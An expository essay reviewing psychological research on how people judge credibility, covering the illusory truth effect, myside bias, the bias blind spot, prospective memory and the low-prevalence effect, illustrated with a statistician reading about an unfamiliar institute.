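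The last two rules usually make people more suspicious, so people who rely on heuristics are not necessarily gullible. But a site with correct spelling and no advertisements satisfies both, as the American College of Pediatricians' page did for some of the Stanford students.

Some of these cues are harder to fake than others. Metzger and Flanagin describe research in which customer reviews predicted trust in an online shop better than the shop's reputation or assurance seals. Trusting reviews more is sensible up to a point, since a shop can put a seal on its own page more easily than it can control what hundreds of customers write. The consistency rule has a similar rationale, but it depends on the second source being independent, since two websites that copied the same press release will agree even if it is wrong.

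Metzger and Flanagin also cite Fogg's theory that a feature of a website affects the site's credibility only if a person both notices the feature and interprets it as a good or bad sign. In a study by Fogg and colleagues, people judging websites considered visual design more than anything else, including the content and the source. Readers who know a lot about a topic use more cues and are less likely to rely on looks alone.

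It is hard to learn how often people use these rules by asking them. Vissenberg (2025), in *Examining adolescents’ systematic and heuristic credibility evaluation strategies of online news*, surveyed 338 Flemish teenagers, who reported using systematic strategies significantly more than heuristic ones. When researchers observed American high-school students doing a similar task, few students investigated the source. The studies differ in country and task, but people probably overestimate how much they check.

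### Does an expertise cue save effort?

Researchers often say that people use credibility heuristics to save effort, but they had seldom measured the effort saved before this study. In *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, Meinert and Krämer (2022) timed 185 people as they chose between two sources.

Their test relies on a distinction between two kinds of decision. In a compensatory decision, a person weighs several cues, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. For example, she might believe a post by an unknown author because it includes a good link. In a non-compensatory decision, she chooses using one cue that separates the options and ignores the rest. On a strict definition, only the second kind is a heuristic, and it should be faster because there is less to consider.

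People decided significantly faster when an expertise cue was present, but their choices still depended partly on the other information. Faster decisions don't necessarily mean less effort, because even a careful comparison could be quicker when one option has a clear advantage. The result supports the view that expertise cues make judgement easier, but it doesn't show that people stop thinking once they see one.

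### Fluency and the illusory truth effect

A claim can also feel true with no source attached. People often treat the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to call the easily read statements true.

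Repetition is a more common source of fluency. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students became more confident in the statements that appeared every time, whether or not they were true, while their ratings of new statements hardly changed. The usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for evidence that the statements are true.

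The mistake resembles the substitution that Kahneman described, in which people answer "Have I seen this before?" or "Is this easy to understand?" instead of "Is this true?". It would also explain why the statistician might find the sick-leave figure more convincing the second time she saw it, even if both articles had taken it from the institute. She would have no new evidence, but she would have a faint sense that she already knew the figure.

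In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested whether knowing the right answer prevents the effect. Students read a set of statements and rated how interesting they were. They then judged the truth of those statements and some new ones, and finally took a test of the relevant facts. Repetition raised the truth ratings even of falsehoods that contradicted what the students knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots.

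The effect is a shift in ratings and not usually a change of mind, so the students need not have come to believe that Scots wear saris. How they seem to have reached their judgements matters more. Fazio and colleagues compared two statistical models of the process. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, they rely on fluency if it is available and consult their knowledge only if it isn't. The second model fitted the data better. Knowledge can't protect people who don't consult it, and here the students seem to have missed an occasion to check.

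Analytic ability doesn't appear to make people less susceptible to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeated. Jonas De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020) combined seven studies with 2,196 participants in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences in Cognitive Ability, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Cognitive Style*. Six used trivia and one used partisan news headlines. The effect appeared in every study, with no evidence that it was smaller in people with higher cognitive ability or a more analytic thinking style. The studies could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

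This finding is about how much repetition shifts a person's judgement. Able people may still be better at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who strongly doubts a false claim can doubt it slightly less after hearing it again and still reject it.

How people first read a statement can affect whether repetition later makes it seem truer. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh asked some participants to judge the accuracy of statements on first reading, and others to judge how interesting the statements were. Repetition later made false statements seem truer to the participants who had judged interest. It had no such effect on those who had judged accuracy if they knew the relevant fact, but it still misled them if they didn't.

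The participants who judged accuracy had no more knowledge or ability than the others, so the question must have prompted them to use what they knew. Accuracy reminders on social media are based on a similar idea. But the question can only help people who already have the relevant knowledge, and the statistician doesn't know who funds the institute.

### A null result with news headlines

Fluency may matter less for news than for trivia statements, which are short and have no political or personal importance. Two recent experiments found no effect of one kind of fluency, how easily reasons come to mind.

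The idea that people judge by how easily evidence comes to mind goes back to a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. People who had to recall six occasions on which they had been assertive then rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence, but they found it hard to recall that many and apparently took the difficulty to mean that they weren't very assertive. By the same logic, a headline should seem more credible to someone who has easily thought of two reasons to believe it than to someone who has struggled to think of six.

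Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, tested this with 128 people in one experiment and 135 in another. From a pool of 38 real and fake headlines, they chose six that students in a pilot study had found neither clearly credible nor clearly incredible. Participants gave two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or two or six why it might be false. In the second experiment, some participants had a 20-second time limit.

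Giving six reasons felt harder, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility in either experiment. The kind of reasons did affect it. In the first experiment, people were randomly assigned to argue that the headlines were true or that they were false. Those who argued that they were true rated them at 4.92 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.65 for those who argued that they were false. Deliberation moved people's judgements towards the side they had been assigned, which did not depend on whether the headlines were real.

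The null result may have been due to the two tasks being too similar in difficulty. Participants found even the easier task difficult, typically rating it 6.83 out of 9, compared with 8 for the harder one. They were also highly engaged, typically spending 18 minutes on the task when giving two reasons per headline and 33 minutes when giving six. People scrolling through the news rarely give headlines this much attention. Tamayo and colleagues suggest that such engagement may itself reduce reliance on fluency.

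The experiments did not vary repetition, so they are not evidence against the illusory truth effect. If anything, one result supports it, since headlines that felt more familiar also seemed more credible, with a correlation of about 0.40. Familiarity may have increased belief, but people may also be readier to think they have seen a headline before if they find it plausible. It is safest to conclude that different kinds of fluency need separate evidence, and that the evidence for the effect of repetition is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of ease of finding reasons.

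### Is believing the default?

All these cues would matter more if people began by believing whatever they understood. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that they do in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991). He sided with Spinoza, who held that understanding an idea includes accepting it and that rejecting it is a second step. Descartes had held that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Since rejecting an idea takes effort, Gilbert reasoned, anything that interrupts that step should leave people believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

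He and his colleagues tested this prediction in 1990 with invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star". After each statement, participants saw whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and they had to press a button. The interruptions made no real difference to how well participants later remembered which statements were true. But they correctly identified only 35 percent of the interrupted false statements, compared with 55 percent of the other false statements, and often remembered false ones as true. If the interruptions had merely disrupted memory, they should have impaired memory for the true statements too.

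In a 1993 experiment, participants read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red. For one group, the false statements made the crime sound worse, and for the other, they made it sound less serious. Among participants who had to search for digits while they read, the first group recommended about 11 years in prison and the second about 6. Among those who read without distraction, the first group recommended about 7 years and the second about 6. Everyone knew what the red text meant, but the distracted readers seem not to have discounted it fully.

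Later researchers found that the effect depends heavily on which statements are used. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that people learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is not a star, so they have little to remember. But if they are told that someone does not own a television, they learn something about how he lives. In their experiments with statements that were informative even when false, interruptions no longer made people remember the false ones as true.

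In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann found that people with firm knowledge of a subject could quickly reject false statements about it, even when distracted. Someone who reads that soft soap is edible, for example, doesn't seem to believe it even briefly. The form of the question may exaggerate the tendency to believe. Chris Street and Daniel Richardson found in 2015 that people leaned towards "true" when they had to choose between "true" and "false", but less so when they could say they were unsure.

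Gilbert's strong claim, that understanding a statement always includes accepting it, therefore looks wrong. A weaker version still holds, that distracted people often fail to mark a claim as false when they have little knowledge to test it against. Fazio found that students rated known falsehoods as truer after repetition. This is compatible with Richter and colleagues' result if people can detect an obvious falsehood quickly but still give some weight to how familiar it feels.

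The exceptions offer little protection against an unfamiliar source. A reader can reject the claim that soap is edible because she knows about soap. But nothing she knows would make her doubt the name "National Institute for Commuter Health", and the claim of a third fewer sick days isn't absurd, nor has she had reason to look it up.

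## Why do able reasoners miss occasions to use their skill?

Some people who can reason well fail to do so because they don't notice that a situation calls for it. Harvard education researchers Perkins and Tishman (2001) argue this in *Dispositional Aspects of Intelligence*. They begin with law students who had excellent academic records and had learned to anticipate an opponent's arguments. When asked about public issues, such as whether a bottle deposit would reduce litter in Massachusetts, these students paid no more attention to the other side than anyone else did.

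The main study involved 320 people, from first-year high-school students to adults who had left education years before. They thought about an issue for a while, took a position if they felt able to, and explained their reasoning. The researchers chose divisive issues with several good reasons on each side. On average, participants gave only about a third as many considerations for the other side as for their own, even counting objections they raised and immediately dismissed.

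Participants also took a short IQ test based on vocabulary. Scores correlated at about .4 to .5 with how well people argued for their own side, but essentially not at all with how well they dealt with the other side. People with higher IQs mostly built a more elaborate case for what they already thought.

In a follow-up with secondary-school pupils, the experimenter listened to each pupil's reasoning, then asked for more reasons for their own side, objections to their own arguments, and reasons for the other side. The pupils could easily give all three, and the number of reasons for the other side rose by about 700 percent on average. The increase is so large partly because pupils had given so few at first (going from one reason to eight is a 700 percent rise), but they clearly could have thought of many more than they did. Nobody pressed the law students in this way, but they could presumably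 have done the same, since they were training to argue cases.

### Sensitivity, inclination and ability

The experimenter's questions made the pupils aware that the other side needed attention and gave them a reason to make the effort. The follow-up therefore can't show whether they had lacked awareness, motivation or both. In *Beyond Abilities*, Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993) had proposed a way to separate the two by dividing good thinking into sensitivity, inclination and ability.

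Sensitivity means noticing an occasion to think, as described earlier, and ability means being able to do the thinking. Inclination means being willing to put in the effort after noticing, whether from motivation, habit or a personal policy. Someone could notice that an argument is one-sided and not care, while another person who cares a great deal about fairness could miss it. Most earlier researchers had combined sensitivity and inclination into a single thinking disposition.

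The division matches the first three of the four explanations for the statistician's lapse on the train. It doesn't obviously cover a person who deliberates and still follows the cue. Some people with high IQs in the bottle-deposit study may have done something similar, since they thought at length but mainly about their own side.

The division also suggests why intelligence tests are a poor guide to everyday thinking. People taking a test know exactly which problem to solve and have a reason to try, so the test mostly measures ability. *Intelligence in the Wild*, a review of related research, concludes that thinking dispositions are stable traits and help explain performance beyond what aptitude measures can predict.

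### Mrs Perez and the three-step task

Perkins and Tishman designed a task to measure the three components separately. In one of its stories, Mrs Perez's employer is relocating. Neither she nor her daughter particularly wants to move, but she decides to go with the company, saying, "I have no other choice". The flaw in her thinking is that she hasn't looked for other options. Participants worked through each flaw in three steps:

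1. They read the story, underlined anything that seemed to be poor thinking, and wrote in the margin what was wrong and how to improve it.
2. They learned that some of Mrs Perez's friends thought she should have looked for more options, while others thought she had tried hard enough. They then described how they would think in her place.
3. They listed several other options for her.

In the first step, people have to find the flaw themselves. In the second, they are told about the flaw but have to decide whether to pursue it. The third tests only whether they can think of alternatives.

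In Study 2, 64 eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old, read four stories with two flaws each. The flaws were either a failure to look for alternatives or a failure to consider both sides. A pupil scored a hit by showing the right kind of thinking, and hits accumulated from one step to the next. Perkins and Tishman then calculated

sensitivity = hits at step 1 / total hits by step 2

inclination = total hits by step 2 / total hits by step 3

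Suppose a class scores 12 hits unaided, 48 by the second step and 60 by the third. Its sensitivity is 12/48, or 0.25, and its inclination is 48/60, or 0.80. The real results were similar, with very low sensitivity. Perkins and Tishman concluded that the main obstacle was failing to spot the flaw and unwillingness to think mattered less.

This may underestimate how unwilling people are to use their skill outside the classroom. Unlike the statistician on the train, the pupils were taking a test, so they had already agreed to make an effort, and the friends' complaint gave them a strong hint about what to write.

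Study 3 dropped the middle step and used shorter stories, so that each of the 105 participants could respond to 18 flaws. Raters scored every response from 1 to 6 for qualities such as open-mindedness and breadth of ideas. Participants' totals averaged 31.8 when they had to find the flaw themselves and 44.68 when they were asked about it directly. The gap of about 13 points was large compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 8.36 and 9.95).

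Some of the gap probably arose because a request for several options invites a fuller answer than a margin note does. Prompting helped, but most participants still didn't think thoroughly. If the totals cover all 18 flaws, the average score per flaw rose only from about 1.8 to 2.5 out of 6.

### Does it help to know what to look for?

Perkins and Tishman saw three possible reasons why people overlook a flaw. They might not know enough to recognise it, or they might know enough but not be watching for flaws. The flaw might also be hard to pick out of a story, even for someone who is knowledgeable and alert.

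The 105 eighth graders in Study 4 received eight one-page stories containing 30 flaws. About half the pupils got copies with the flawed passages underlined. About half of each group also received instructions urging them to read critically and a list of five things to look for, such as places where it is important to consider another explanation.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
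| **Flaws not underlined** | | |
| Found | 40% | 37% |
| Found and explained | 35% | 31% |
| Explained, out of those found | 88% | 84% |
| **Flaws underlined** | | |
| Explained | 67% | 85% |

The list did not help pupils find flaws. Each group had only about 26 pupils, so the three-point difference is not evidence that the list did harm, and the study could have missed a small benefit. But among pupils without the list, underlining raised the share of flaws explained from 35 to 67 percent.

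Once pupils had found a flaw, they could say what was wrong with it 88 percent of the time. This slightly overstates their ability, because they presumably found the flaws they understood best. When flaws were underlined for them, including ones they would have missed, the figure was 67 percent without the list and 85 percent with it. So some pupils lacked knowledge that the list could supply, but the list helped them only when they already knew which passage to apply it to.

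This counts against general advice to be critical. Someone told to watch for weak evidence must still recognise which sentences in an article the advice applies to. Perkins and Tishman cite a similar experiment by Stephen Norris, who gave some people guidelines such as "seek alternative explanations" before a test of critical thinking. They did not score significantly differently from people given no guidelines.

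However, all the pupils in Study 4 were already looking for poor thinking, because that was the task. The results suggest that further advice adds little for people who are already searching, but they are weaker evidence of how a reminder would affect someone reading casually. When Brashier and her colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of trivia statements, the question prompted them to use what they knew. But each question covered only one short statement, so people also knew what to check.

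None of Studies 2 to 4 asked anyone to judge a source, and at least two of them tested only eighth graders. A statistician would presumably spot a biased sample more often than a 13-year-old would spot Mrs Perez's mistake, but might do no better than the 13-year-old with an unfamiliar organisation. The stories contained the flaws that readers had to spot, whereas no sentence on the minimum-wage website that Wineburg and McGrew used revealed that a public relations firm had created it. Readers of that site had to treat the unfamiliar name itself as the reason to look further.

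### Is noticing just another kind of ability?

Sensitivity might be little more than ability if the people who notice flaws are simply the abler ones. Study 3 gives this idea some support. Scores for finding flaws correlated at .72 with scores for answering direct questions about them, so each could account for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² = 0.52). Some of this overlap may have arisen because both measures used the same stories and rating scale.

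School grades, however, correlated .61 with ability but only .36 with sensitivity, which suggests that academic success depends more on answering set questions than on noticing unasked ones. Perkins and Tishman call the overall pattern ambiguous. In Study 4, vocabulary scores also correlated somewhat more strongly with explaining underlined flaws than with finding and explaining flaws unaided, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. The IQ scores in Study 2 showed no clear pattern.

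Able people could miss many occasions to think even if scores with and without a prompt were perfectly correlated. If everyone scored 13 points lower without a prompt, the ranking of participants would stay the same, but the best reasoners would still fall well short of what they could do. The studies are therefore better evidence that people in general overlook flaws they could explain than that some people are especially bad at noticing them.

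Willingness to think looks more clearly separate from ability. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire about need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Perkins and Tishman cite a review in which correlations between need for cognition and intelligence ranged from −.03 to .32. But the questionnaire relies on self-reports, and someone who enjoys hard problems may still fail to notice one.

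### Myside bias and intelligence

The law students' one-sided reasoning is an example of myside bias, the tendency to produce, test and weigh evidence in ways that favour one's existing opinions. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews a series of studies in which the size of this bias was barely related to intelligence.

In a series of experiments, Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave participants descriptions of flawed research whose conclusions either supported or contradicted their beliefs. Participants with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques overall, but were just as inclined as others to judge research more harshly when it contradicted their beliefs. Stanovich and West compared students of higher and lower ability on 15 issues where people's circumstances or loyalties influenced their beliefs. Smokers, for instance, were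 less likely to acknowledge the dangers of second-hand smoke. The bias was no smaller in the higher-ability group on any of the 15 issues.

In another experiment, some participants read that a German model was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 percent thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4 percent thought Germany should ban it. The statistic was real and described the Explorer. More intelligent participants showed the same difference as the rest.

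Participants saw only one version of the question, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would judge the other country's car the same way. Likewise, people who read a claim they like from a friendly source don't usually see the same claim from a hostile source beside it. But some of the difference may not be bias, since an American could reasonably hesitate to tell another country what to ban.

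Stanovich and colleagues contrast these results with those for syllogisms, where abler people keep their beliefs out of their reasoning, but only when they are told to. Participants in studies of myside bias get no such instruction, so the abler ones don't use their extra ability. The syllogism instructions supply what Perkins and Tishman call sensitivity, which is noticing when to use a skill.

Nearly all these results come from university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which tends to weaken correlations. Stanovich and colleagues reply that this should still have left at least small correlations, but several were zero. A zero can also come from an unreliable measure, and *Overemphasized "g"* argues that researchers need to show that tests of bias are reliable before treating rationality as separate from intelligence.

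Myside bias may also be unusual. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that measures of rational thinking generally correlate positively with the ability to solve novel problems. In *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Stanovich's group maintains that many other biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. A later study by Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, supports this only in part. It gave 404 people one version of each of six such problems. More able people were less prone to three biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They were no less prone to the other three, including the halo effect, which Huber and colleagues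 suspected in reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name.

Whether analytic people are also more partisan about news is a separate and disputed question.

### The bias blind spot

Someone who knows that a famous name can sway her judgement has a reason to double-check it. But most people think that biases affect others more than themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. To measure it, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, described 14 biases and asked people how susceptible they and the average American were to each, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is simple:

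blind spot = rating of the average American − rating of oneself

172 people rated the average American's susceptibility to the halo effect at 5.89 and their own at 4.16. In five further samples totalling 661 people, 85 percent showed a blind spot across the 14 biases, and only one person clearly showed the reverse.

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who did better on several measures of thinking, including the SAT and the Cognitive Reflection Test, had slightly larger blind spots. They also found little relationship between the size of people's blind spots and how biased they actually were. The finding about blind spots concerned how people see themselves, but a *New Yorker* article took the study to mean that clever people are more biased. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the researchers had stated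 that most biases are less common among people of higher ability.

Attempts to confirm the link with ability have had mixed results.

| Study | Measure of ability | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Verbal SAT, self-reported | 248 | .10 (not significant) |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Maths SAT, self-reported | 248 | −.13 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | 12-question version of the CRT | 101 | −.23 |
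| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 1 | Short reasoning test | 653 | .20 |
| Mandel and colleagues, experiment 2 | Short reasoning test | 404 | .20 |

West's team asked about biases in reasoning, such as anchoring, while Scopelliti's asked mainly about social ones, such as the halo effect. This difference doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Mandel and colleagues used Scopelliti's 14 biases in their first experiment and still found a positive correlation. Mandel's team used larger samples and tested ability directly, so their results deserve more weight. But a correlation of .20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation, and it arose because abler people rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment but rated others as more biased in the second. It is safest to say that ability doesn't reliably reduce the blind spot.

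The blind spot has held up in preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, but its meaning is less clear. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants are told that people in general show a certain bias and then asked how much the average person shows it. Those who give a high rating are repeating what they have just read, but they have read nothing about how to rate themselves. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while ratings of themselves were split almost evenly around it. An earlier study by Emily Pronin and colleagues fits this explanation, since people mostly rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves.

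Scientists give similar answers about their own work. *Biases in ecological research* reports a survey in which researchers thought their own studies were at much lower risk of bias than other studies in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. The survey measured only opinions, so senior scientists may really be more careful. If they aren't, experience has made them more confident but no less biased.

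The blind spot may also affect what people do. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a larger blind spot gave less weight to advice and benefited less from training designed to reduce a different bias. They didn't test how people check sources, but someone who thinks that official-sounding names fool only other people would have little reason to look up such a name.

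## What does checking sources cost in attention?

Watching for doubtful sources while reading leaves less attention for the text itself. Type 2 processing needs working memory, and if the statistician on the train is using hers to follow an argument about sick leave, she can't also be wondering who runs the institute. She can switch between the two, but then she reads more slowly and may lose track of the argument.

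Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of chest scans for signs of lung cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one stack, and only four radiologists reported it. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. A careful reader who is searching hard for a gap in an argument may similarly overlook an odd publisher, though this is only an analogy.

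Kruglanski and Thompson's persuasion experiment applies more directly to judging sources. Students who had to remember a number while they read did not consider the writer's expertise. The Stanford fact checkers avoided this problem by investigating the publisher first.

Some evidence also takes more effort to read. Shi and Das (2023), in *True or false?*, recorded pupil size, which increases with mental effort, while 40 people used a mock fact-checking website to judge claims about COVID-19. Headlines that contradicted a claim seemed to demand more effort, whether the claim was true or false. This may be one reason people like to stop at the first source that agrees.

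### Headlines judged in a hurry

If deliberation needs attention, people short of attention should make more mistakes about what is true. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with 1,012 people recruited online. Each person saw 16 headlines from social media, half true and half false, and judged whether each one accurately described a real event. Half the headlines suited Republicans and half suited Democrats.

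About 600 participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had to answer within seven seconds, the average reading time in a pilot study, while remembering a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then saw the headline again, with no dots to remember, and could take as long as they liked. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, without restrictions.

The second look reduced belief in false headlines and left belief in true ones about the same. Bago and colleagues estimated the change in the odds that a person would call a headline accurate, using the same kind of model as Tomkins and colleagues used for peer review. The coefficient for the second response was −0.38, with a further 0.36 if the headline was true. If false headlines are the baseline, as the pattern suggests, the odds change by these multiples:

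false headlines: *e*^(−0.38) ≈ 0.68

true headlines: *e*^(−0.38 + 0.36) ≈ 0.98

Suppose people in a hurry accept a false headline 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the odds by 0.68 would lower the rate to about 23 percent. That is a useful improvement, but most people who believed the headline at first would still believe it.

The comparison between groups gave a slightly different result for true headlines. People in a hurry believed fewer of the true headlines that didn't suit their politics than people who had never been rushed, but both groups believed the true headlines that did suit their politics equally. The hurried group also believed more of the false headlines. A shortage of attention can therefore make people too sceptical as well as too trusting.

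First impressions sometimes persisted. In a preliminary study with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, those who revised a quick answer were somewhat worse at telling true from false than those who had taken their time. There was a similar effect in the main experiment for headlines that didn't suit a person's politics. Thinking about an article later may not fully make up for having skimmed it.

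The experiment combined a time limit with a memory task, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The wording of the question also prompted participants to think about accuracy, but the statistician on the train gets no such prompt. She also couldn't work out who pays for the institute just by thinking longer.

### Remembering to check

Suppose the statistician decides to look up any organisation she doesn't recognise. She then has to remember to do so when one comes up, while she is busy reading. Psychologists call this kind of remembering prospective memory. People also rely on it to take a pill with dinner or pass on a message when they see a friend.

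In a typical experiment, participants do a continuous task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are real words, and must also press a special key if a certain target appears. Rebekah Smith reported in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory* (2003) that participants who had to remember the key press were slower at the main task even when no target was present. She concluded that preparing for the target used some of their limited attention.

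In Smith's theory, remembering an intention of this kind always takes some attention. Cohen (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, notes that it may do so only in the setting where people expect to act. The statistician would then need to think about unfamiliar organisations only while she is reading. Cohen also found that the amount of attention needed depends on how many cues a person has to watch for. This is a reason to doubt the value of the long website checklists that schools have used, if readers have to keep every item in mind.

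Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel disagree that remembering an intention always takes attention. In their multiprocess theory, people sometimes monitor for the target, but sometimes the target brings the intention back to mind. *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (2005) reports experiments that support this. A target such as the word "tortoise" is easy to notice for someone already thinking about the meanings of words. The syllable "tor" is harder to notice because nothing in the main task draws attention to syllables, so people have to keep looking for it.

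According to *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance*, people can remember an intention without slowing down on their main task if the target is very conspicuous, is closely related to the task, or is something the task directs attention to. An unfamiliar publisher usually meets none of these conditions. Its name is somewhere on the page, but a person can follow the whole argument without looking at it. Remembering to check sources is therefore probably more like watching for the syllable "tor" than for the word "tortoise", although these experiments did not test publishers.

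According to *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, emphasising the importance of an intention increases monitoring and, for targets like "tor", makes people more likely to remember, but it also slows the main task further. Monitoring only where a target seems likely takes less attention, and *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* (Peper and Ball, 2023), which combined earlier studies, found it effective. The statistician might watch for doubtful publishers when she follows a link from a stranger and relax when she opens a journal she knows. But she would not be watching when she opened a site that imitates a respectable medical organisation.

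The slowing may not measure attention. Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, contrast the monitoring account with the newer delay theory, in which people simply wait a little longer before each response so that they don't answer the main question before they have had a chance to recognise the target. The statistician would read more slowly under either account, but if delay theory is right, she need not have less attention left for the argument.

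### Missing what is rarely there

People also miss what they are looking for more often when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search for tools in cluttered images, a little like X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

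Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe and his colleagues asked radiologists to read 100 breast scans, of which 50 showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also added the same 100 cases to the normal workload over many months. In North American screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers during their normal work, more than twice the rate in the test. Being in a test may explain some of the difference, but newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical smears show similar effects.

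People miss the rarest targets at the highest rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

People seem to keep their ability to recognise a rare target but to want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that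 some weak results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller than the average.

Boredom may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 percent of trials for some participants and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the trials, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers allowed for this, the rarity of the target explained little more. But the researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, and their statistical models gave conflicting results on whether rare targets made minds wander more. They conclude that rarity probably has some effect of its own.

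If false claims and misleading publishers are rare in what a person reads, she may miss them for the same reasons. This is an inference, because finding a tool in a picture is very different from doubting a sentence. There is some direct evidence for headlines, though. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to a news feed that was either mostly true or mostly false. They made more and faster mistakes on whichever type of headline was less common. After many true headlines, they were more likely to mistake a false one for a true one. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a replication in which participants had an incentive.

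In Orchinik's statistical model, the mistakes come from people's first intuitions, which shift towards whatever has been common so far and partly persist in a new feed. Most of the news Americans see is true, so readers may learn to expect truth simply from experience, whether or not they are right to.

The effect may be weaker in everyday reading than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more inclined to answer "nothing there" when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming how rare the targets were. Readers seldom get such feedback, but they also seldom find out that a source has fooled them, so they have little chance to correct their expectations. Wolfe reports that most of the remedies his group tried in the laboratory failed, but a short burst of frequent targets with full feedback seemed to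 help people find rare ones afterwards.

### Why does effort feel costly?

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues proposed that thinking hard feels unpleasant because of what a person gives up to do it. On this view, a task feels harder when the next best use of working memory seems more valuable. The statistician would find checking the institute more tiresome if she had an absorbing novel in her bag than if she had nothing else to do.

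Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen set out a related theory in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). They use "control" for the deliberate direction of thought towards a goal, and argue that the brain chooses how much control to apply by estimating what it will gain:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

- **EVC** is the expected value of control, the net benefit of directing thought in a particular way.
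- **Signal** is the control a person might apply, including both its aim and its intensity. She might search for the institute's funders, for example, and do so thoroughly or in passing.
- **State** is her situation, such as how unfamiliar the name is and how much time she has before her stop.
- **Pr(outcome | signal, state)** is the probability of a particular outcome, given that situation and that choice of control. One possible outcome is that she discovers a lobbying firm behind the institute.
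- **Value(outcome)** is how good or bad that outcome would be, including its later consequences.
- **Σ** means adding up probability times value for every possible outcome.
- **Cost(signal)** is the cost of the control itself, which rises with its intensity.

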